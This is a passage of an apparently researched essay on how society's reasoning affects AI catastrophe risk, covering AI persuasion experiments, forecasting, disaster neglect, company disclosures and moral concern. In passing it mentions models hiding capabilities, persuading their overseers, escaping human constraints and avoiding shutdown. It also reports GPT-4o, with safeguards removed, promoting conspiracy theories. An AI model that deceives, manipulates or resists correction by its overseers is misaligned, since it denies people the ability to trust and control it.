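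The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were also almost unable to detect falsehoods. The correlation between the share of inaccurate information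 they received and how strongly they felt their partner had lied was only 0.05.

AI can be about as persuasive when it argues for conspiracy theories as when it argues against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with safeguards in place, had similar effects in both directions. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect by about two-thirds when it promoted conspiracies, but left its effect about the same when it debunked them. A correction after the conversation also brought belief below its starting level.

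Instructing models to be truthful is not a complete defence. A separate experiment on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland had more than 5,800 participants. According to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), models could spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

A weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers arranged the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle was that the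 subject rarely came up. Although the researchers encouraged conversations about economics, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the argument.

AI's persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So there is good evidence that AI can win an argument, but much less that it can quietly change a whole country's views.

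The danger may be greater for the people who oversee AI. An engineer who works with a model all day and asks it about its own test results gives it constant opportunities to persuade. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a similar situation on a small scale. People answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the advice 67% of the time if the adviser was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, they followed the advice 38% of the time if the adviser was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong. Someone judging whether an advanced system is secretly dangerous may not learn whether they were right until it is too late.

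### AI as an aid to reasoning

The same abilities can help people think better, as the debunking conversations and the improved decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment show. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a trial with 991 people making forecasts, and those given an AI assistant improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped, so the benefit may have come partly from having something to argue with.

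AI can also help groups deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system to read people's opinions on a divisive question and draft a statement the group could support. In their 2024 study of several thousand British participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. This doesn't show that the groups' views became more accurate, because a group can agree on a false claim and political opinions have no agreed correct answers to check against.

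Forecasting does have one, eventually, which makes it the most direct way to measure this societal condition. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a single event it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

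In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters therefore score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, which is terrible, and the experts score 0.84. If AI had failed, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, both excellent. Because one event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, a useful score is an average over many. The formula rewards honesty, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

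AI systems now do well by this kind of measure. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives average scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters in October 2025. By July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described the best systems and the best humans as too close to tell apart. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and a plateau at this level would support that prediction.

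It is less clear that anyone will listen to AI forecasters. An Astral Codex Ten article reports that two of them put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with verification of data centre activity, at 1% and 2.2%. The article's author, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, set the forecasts aside on the grounds that these systems have proved themselves only on shorter and more ordinary questions. That may well be correct, but people can say the same about any forecast they dislike.

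### The record on AI progress

The 2022 Olympiad forecasts came from a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with particular views about existential risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

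Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results that occurred on the Olympiad and on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all the resolved questions, they were about equally accurate. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individuals, which is consistent with the jury theorem. The median did not prevent the error about AI, because most forecasters had erred in the same direction.

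Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so knowing who had the best record did little to settle how large the risk is. This could change as more questions resolve, starting with the next group in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. *Introducing LEAP* describes wide disagreement among the experts about how fast AI will change society. In a small example of good collective reasoning, the institute revised its account of the early results after a reader found an error in how it had presented one question.

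In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

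The panel still seemed to be behind the pace of AI progress. It forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

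*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known for a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. They may have been following the evidence, but the changes also suggest that a government shouldn't build a plan around any single date.

Accuracy scores are of limited use for existential risk because the events are rare, feedback takes decades, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose supplementing them with reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of skilled forecasters try to predict each other's median answer and learn within days how well they did. Shared errors limit this method, as they limit the jury theorem, because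 two teams with the same blind spot would predict each other very well and both be wrong. Karger and colleagues accept that the method is an imperfect substitute and want to check it against questions that do resolve.

### What surveys of trust and discernment miss

Forecasting tournaments test a small number of unusual people. To study the wider public, researchers often use surveys of trust in scientists, governments or the news. Trust matters because most people cannot check claims about AI for themselves, but it is only valuable when the source deserves it, which these surveys don't measure. In the conspiracy experiment, for example, trust in AI rose more among people whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than among people whom it had argued out of one (0.37 points).

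Tests of misinformation discernment come closer. Participants typically rate the accuracy of true and false headlines, and their score is the average rating of the true ones minus the average rating of the false ones. The subtraction matters because it gives a score of zero to someone who rejects every headline, true or false.

These tests use claims that fact-checkers have already settled, but even experts often haven't settled the important questions about AI, such as whether a model is hiding what it can do. The tests also measure individuals, whereas collective reasoning depends on how people interact. A regulator could employ very discerning people and still reason badly if it ignored what they wrote.

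### Would better reasoning also speed up AI?

Researchers who reason well abandon bad ideas sooner, so better collective reasoning might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Developers might also benefit before governments do. The Astral Codex Ten article predicts that finance and well-run businesses will readily adopt AI forecasting, but expresses much less confidence that governments will. More information can also make a race worse if it reveals to each side how close the other is.

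The usual reply is that the kind of reasoning that improves matters more than the amount of improvement. Companies already earn large rewards for reasoning well about how to make AI more capable, so a general improvement may add little there. They earn much smaller rewards for correctly judging that a product is too dangerous to release, so that judgment has more room to improve.

Better reasoning could raise the risk by speeding up AI development or lower it by making leaders more likely to heed warnings, so the overall result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 50% chance of making a system safe in time, and that if they fail, leaders have a 20% chance of heeding the warnings and stopping. The risk is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Now suppose that better reasoning speeds up development, so the chance of making the system safe in time falls to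 45%. If leaders become 40% likely to heed the warnings, the risk falls to 0.55 × 0.6, or 33%. If they become only 25% likely to, it rises to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41%. In this example, better reasoning lowers the risk only if leaders become more than about 27% likely to heed the warnings.

Nobody has measured either effect. The reply is most convincing for improvements aimed at particular decisions, such as giving regulators the skill to interpret a company's safety tests, because such improvements do little to make models more capable. It is least convincing for general tools such as AI research assistants, which developers can use at least as well as anyone trying to restrain them.

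## Why are rare disasters neglected, and does that make an AI catastrophe more likely?

A group can reason well about the questions it considers and still spend almost no time on the most dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Woodside suspected that this happens with tail risks. Psychologists, political scientists and economists explain this neglect differently. Their explanations call for different remedies, and some apply to AI better than others.

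### Learning from experience

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it by asking whether a random English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people wrongly choose the first because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". People have no examples to recall of a disaster that has never happened, so the same habit can make it seem unlikely.

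Experience can mislead people even about events that do happen. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked people to choose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. About two-thirds of the people who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with fewer than a third of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons and watching what happened. Many in the second group had pressed only a few times and had seldom or never seen the big loss.

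An AI company is in a similar position. If each model release carried a 1% chance of disaster, the company would still have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of making fifty releases without a disaster. In that case, its engineers would have had only reassuring experiences.

The same research suggests that the public may instead give the risk too much weight. People tend to do this with rare events they have only read about, and most people know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions and films. So this kind of neglect is more likely among developers and officials who watch AI systems behave well every day.

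People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If concern for human lives works at all like this, a catastrophe that kills a billion people will not seem a thousand times worse than one that kills a million.

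### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Even voters who understand a danger may not reward politicians for preventing it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this by combining presidential election results from about 3,100 American counties between 1988 and 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal spending. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparation, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effects of anything that influenced the whole country in a given election.

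Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and overall it took about $27,000 of relief to win one vote. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

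Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra $6.7 million of preparation prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. They put the total at about $15 when they included later cycles, with a discount for interest and for wear on things like flood walls. Their standard error implies that the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 for every dollar spent, though even the low figure exceeds the cost. These figures are averages over the projects that the government chose to fund, so the next project on the list would probably save less.

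Healy and Malhotra then looked for the reason voters ignored preparation. Voters ignored even projects that started and finished within one president's term, which suggests the problem wasn't that a successor got the credit. Bigger projects won no more votes. Support seemed to depend on who received the money, since relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI safety, because spending on it doesn't give money directly to individuals.

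Later research is more hopeful. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparation, as summarised in 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Both findings could be true if people value preparation when someone raises the subject but forget about it when they vote. Politicians may also misread their voters, which should be easier to fix.

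Hurricanes recur, so a country can learn from them. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that societies mismanage very rare catastrophes because they can't learn from experience. In the "tragedy of the commons", by contrast, each fisherman gains by catching too many fish, but the village can watch its stocks shrink and learn to set limits. Wiener considers the inability to learn from rare catastrophes a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty alone.

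Wiener attributes the neglect of rare disasters to a lack of memorable examples, people's numbness to mass death, and weak deterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or an election defeat does little if the catastrophe might destroy the courts and the government. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers.

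### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Neglect can also be profitable. Imagine that a company can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is

0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

which is ten times what the company would earn. But the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than everything it has, so its own expected loss is

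0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

It expects to come out $9.5 billion ahead, and releases the model.

The company would keep making this choice until the chance of disaster reached 2%, since 2% of $500 billion is $10 billion. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would stop at 0.01%, which is 200 times lower. The company can accept this extra risk even if everyone in it is informed and rational, and better forecasts would not change the decision.

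The example leaves out the benefit to customers, who might gain far more from the model than the company earns. If the total benefit exceeded $100 billion, the release would be worthwhile for society on these numbers. The example also leaves out executives' concern for their own lives and families, which gives them reasons to avoid a catastrophe that don't appear in the share price. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of the risk, but no insurer could pay $100 trillion either. For the largest harms, governments would need rules that apply before a release, such as mandatory tests.

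*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes much the same problem. The experts it surveyed rated users more vulnerable than developers, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the burden itself, while everyone gets the benefits.

### What would more attention achieve?

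Neglect makes a catastrophe more likely only if attention would lead people to do something useful. The same survey gives a rough estimate of how much this would help. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

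The experts did this for one scenario in which governments and companies carried on as before, and another in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Existing practices continue | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

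The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if existing practices continued. With pragmatic efforts, only five were above 10%, although none fell below 5%. The experts evidently thought fairly ordinary measures would remove a large part of the danger.

This is weak evidence about what the measures would achieve, because the survey didn't specify them. Each expert had to imagine some, and almost anyone would rate a world with precautions as safer than one without them.

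The percentages may also be too high. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. The threshold for a catastrophe is also low compared with most definitions, since $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The different thresholds explain much of this gap, but perhaps not all.

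### What researchers expect and what they work on

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A separate group, asked about the chance that a failure to control AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. These figures can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers clearly did not have precise probabilities in mind, but their answers show that the danger is not a fringe concern in the field.

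Few researchers study the risk of an AI catastrophe, however. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. The figure leaves out unpublished work inside companies and includes work on everyday reliability that has little to do with catastrophe. It also doesn't show what the right share would be, which depends on how much additional researchers could achieve.

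Some AI experts may not know the arguments for catastrophic risk well. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is one of the central arguments for expecting a loss of control, and it holds that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

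National risk registers give some idea of what governments notice. Britain's 2023 register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually weakens a country, so AI did not get the likelihood and impact scores given to emergencies such as pandemics. In the United States, the 2022 statute on global catastrophic risk required an assessment, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The assessment covers AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Being listed is only a small step, since a government can list a risk for years without preparing for it.

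### What large companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed measure. It examined 539 public documents from 200 companies, using the same 24 risks as the Delphi survey. The companies were the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Companies that acknowledged risks mostly mentioned familiar ones. Among the top 100, 41 mentioned discrimination and 35 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, but only four mentioned dangerous capabilities and two mentioned misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals). None mentioned the centralisation of power or competition between developers. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the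 risks that experts considered most severe than other risks.

Much of this silence is harmless, since the sample includes companies like Nestlé and McDonald's, which few people would expect to warn shareholders about misalignment. The silence of AI developers matters more. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which have written a great deal about catastrophic risk, because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew it.

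A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it in public, or mention it and do nothing. But the economic explanation predicts this pattern. Discrimination can lead to lawsuits that a company has to pay for, while most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on other people.

Mandatory disclosure might help. When Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions are much easier to measure than the chance of losing control of an AI system, so a similar rule for AI might lead to a lot of vague disclosures.

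### Public concern and public priorities

Wiener expected the public to worry less than experts, but this may not hold for AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality American surveys and found more people negative about AI than positive in each. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Asking about the danger probably produces some of the concern. The answers also don't show whether people think extinction is likely or a remote but horrible possibility.

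Many Americans also want something done about AI. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said that it was. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Telling a pollster that AI is worrying takes little effort. Politicians care more about whether that worry changes anyone's vote, and the evidence that it does is weaker. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the November elections. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living came up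 in 93% of answers, and AI and data centres in 6%.

The staff were guessing what voters wanted and may have been wrong, as legislators apparently are about disaster preparation. But their guesses influence what Congress spends its time on. Voters who do care about AI may also struggle to express that concern when they vote. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in July 2026 which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither.

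### How fast governments changed their tone

Political attention can shift within weeks. On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).

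By early November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). In a speech on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

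That November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

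A measure of attention based on speeches would have swung wildly over these two months. Budgets, inspectors and laws change more slowly and are better evidence that a government's concern will last. Attention to powerful AI also isn't the same as caution, since a government that starts to take superintelligence seriously may decide it has to build it first.

Sudden public concern can also be unhelpful. Kuran and Sunstein study "availability cascades", in which each person who repeats a worry makes it easier for others to recall and therefore to believe. The resulting pressure can produce useful or wasteful laws. Kuran and Sunstein suggest better protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and creating a scientific database that anyone can consult. Without these measures, a government might respond to a dramatic AI accident by regulating whatever had been in the news and neglecting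 larger dangers.

### What happens after false alarms?

People who warn about rare disasters may lose their audience because the disaster usually doesn't happen. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics have used the episode to mock AI warnings ever since.

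There is good evidence that false alarms can do harm. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

Failed warnings should lower people's trust in the experts who gave them, but not by too much. Suppose experts say that each new generation of AI models has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and ten generations pass without one. If the experts were right, there was still a 35% chance of this happening (0.9^10). Someone who initially thought 10% and zero were equally likely to be the true chance should now think it 26% likely that the experts were right (0.35 / 1.35). That is well below the initial 50%, but still far too high to dismiss the experts.

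This calculation is possible only because the experts gave a number. A warning that AI "could destroy us all" is much harder to use for updating beliefs. It also helps if experts say in advance which observations would make their warning more or less credible, so that their silence after a quiet year doesn't look like an admission that they were wrong. Neither step helps much if a precaution works so well that the public concludes there was never any danger.

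### Should tiny probabilities dominate every decision?

Another objection is that this way of thinking has no limit. If a disaster is bad enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it can outweigh everything else in a calculation of expected harm. Philosophers discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause an unimaginably large harm unless someone hands over their wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the mugger can always name a harm large enough to make handing it over look rational.

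Most people would keep the wallet, and they can still take AI risk seriously, because estimates of that risk are far higher than the probability in the wallet example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. Governments routinely spend money on dangers less likely than that.

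The reply is less convincing for a single policy, which might reduce the chance of extinction by only one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, this would still save 8,000 lives in expectation, which could justify spending a fair amount of money, but not an unlimited amount. The numbers become much harder to handle if we also count people who might live in the future.

Wiener adds that precautions can create catastrophic risks. Delaying AI, for example, might also delay a vaccine that could have stopped a pandemic. A government therefore has to compare the dangers of taking a precaution with the dangers of not taking it, and cannot decide based on a small probability of disaster alone.

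### Does it distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and fraud. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

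People can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills at once. A regulator with thirty staff has to choose what they work on, and the experiments can't show what it would choose. The objection is therefore more plausible when applied to money and staff time than to public opinion.

Large companies' documents, though, cover discrimination more than misalignment, which shows that present harms already get most of these companies' attention. Some measures also help with both kinds of harm. Inspectors with access to a company's models and internal records could look for discrimination and for signs that a system is deceiving its operators, although each task would require different skills.

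## Does wider moral concern make catastrophe less likely?

A society that takes rare disasters seriously still has to decide whose losses count. If it counts only its own living citizens, a disaster on another continent will look less serious, and so will one that prevents future generations from existing. This is why Hendrycks and Woodside include wider moral circles on their list.

Besides foreigners, animals and future people, a moral circle could include AI systems if they turn out to have experiences. People's concern comes in degrees, since most people care more about a cousin than a stranger, and more about a stranger than a fish. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) describe the circle as a gradient with many dimensions, and distinguish the circle people report in surveys from the one their choices imply. About 87% of American adults think farmed animals can feel pain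 roughly as well as humans, yet only 5% or 6% call themselves vegetarian, and around 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms.

### Has the circle been growing?

In 1869, the historian William Lecky wrote that human benevolence begins with the family and slowly expands to include a nation, all of humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that altruism began as a tendency to help relatives and allies, and that reasoning then extended it, because people who have to justify their conduct to others find it hard to explain why their own group's interests should count for more.

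Historians dispute parts of this story. The psychologist Steven Pinker supported it in 2011 with figures showing a long decline in violence. A group of historians replied in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021) that the figures for prehistoric and medieval times were unreliable. Killing might also fall because of better policing, with no change in whom people care about.

The abolition of the British slave trade is a similar case. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the trade largely because Caribbean slavery was losing its economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still very profitable, and Anthis and Paez side with Drescher. This matters for AI because if economic change was the main reason moral concern widened in the past, moral campaigning may not widen it much now.

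The moral circle has also shrunk in places. Anthis and Paez point out that some societies care less than they used to about the wishes of dead ancestors, and that some Roman philosophers extended natural rights to all animals while later philosophers excluded them. They think factory farming has narrowed the circle considerably, if the circle is judged by people's choices instead of their opinions.

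### When would self-interest not be enough?

Even selfish people want to stay alive, as Hendrycks and Woodside conceded, so wider moral concern should matter most when a person's own interests favour risking everyone else's.

Suppose a 75-year-old leader expects to live ten more years. Rushing AI development would bring a 5% chance of human extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 50% chance of medicine that adds thirty years to the leader's life. Rushing would therefore raise the leader's expected remaining life from 10 years to 0.95 × (10 + 0.5 × 30), or almost 24, so a selfish leader would rush. A leader who cared about younger and future people would be more inclined to wait, because most of them could get the medicine later without that risk.

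*Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* calls this attitude "generational egoism" and describes it as a risk factor for several catastrophes, including misaligned AI. It suggests freezing people so that they might wake up in the distant future and so have selfish reasons to protect it. If that worked, the leader could also wait without missing out.

Moral concern can also change which disaster a government tries to prevent. Suppose it can eliminate either a 1% chance of extinction or a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity. With eight billion people alive, the extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and the pandemic risk to 100 million, so a government that counts only living people should eliminate the pandemic risk. If it also counts future people, preventing extinction is far more important, because the world could recover from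 the pandemic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given 10^16 future lives as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, and a 1% chance of losing them amounts to an expected loss of 100 trillion lives.

This reversal depends on the belief that it is a loss if happy people never exist. Many philosophers reject that belief, and ordinary people seem unsure. When researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

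### If AI fixes whose interests count

Anthis and Paez are more interested in how good the future will be than in whether humanity survives. They worry about "value lock-in", which could happen if an AI system became society's main decision-maker and kept the values it had at that moment. If those values gave no weight to animals, or to computer programs that can suffer, the result could be suffering on an enormous scale. Widening the moral circle would therefore be very valuable before lock-in but almost useless afterwards.

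Wider moral concern would not make extinction less likely. It would reduce the chance that humanity survives into a future that is terrible for most of the beings in it, which might count as an existential catastrophe in Toby Ord's sense. The effect also depends on whose values the AI system adopts. If a handful of people control the system, the breadth of their moral concern matters much more than that of the average citizen.

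Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2013 that trying to change society's long-term values should not be a priority. He reasoned that values change anyway when people reflect on them, and that the efforts of people promoting competing values may partly cancel out. The first reason is weaker if values could be locked in before people have had time to reflect.

Wider moral concern might even make someone less keen for humanity to survive. Anthis and Paez describe a choice about whether to create a world with a 99% chance of being blissful and a 1% chance of being full of extreme suffering, and they expect many people to refuse. Someone who thinks about humanity's future this way, and who cares about every animal, may not be sure that extinction would be worse than survival. But in surveys reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman,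 Caviola and colleagues, 2026), only between 6% and 9% of Americans and Chinese said it would be good if humanity died out within a century, and more than 65% said it would be bad.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the last two was much bigger, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future.

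In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people see human extinction as uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people (instead of the 99% in Derek Parfit's original thought experiment), and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second were treating extinction as uniquely bad.

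Some participants saw a different version. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that any survivors' descendants would eventually enjoy a very long and wonderful future. The table gives the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad.

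| Version | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the percentage in both countries. Many people seem to have simply not thought about future generations, rather than to have excluded them from their moral circle. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to take extinction more seriously, because reminding people is easier than changing their values. The zebra version probably had an effect because participants felt less strongly about the individual victims. Among Americans, the difference between the sterility version and the basic version was small enough that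 it could be due to chance.

The last column shows answers from people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Their answers might mean that seeing extinction as uniquely bad leads people to work on preventing it. But many of them had probably encountered Parfit's argument after joining those groups, so joining could have led them to see extinction that way.

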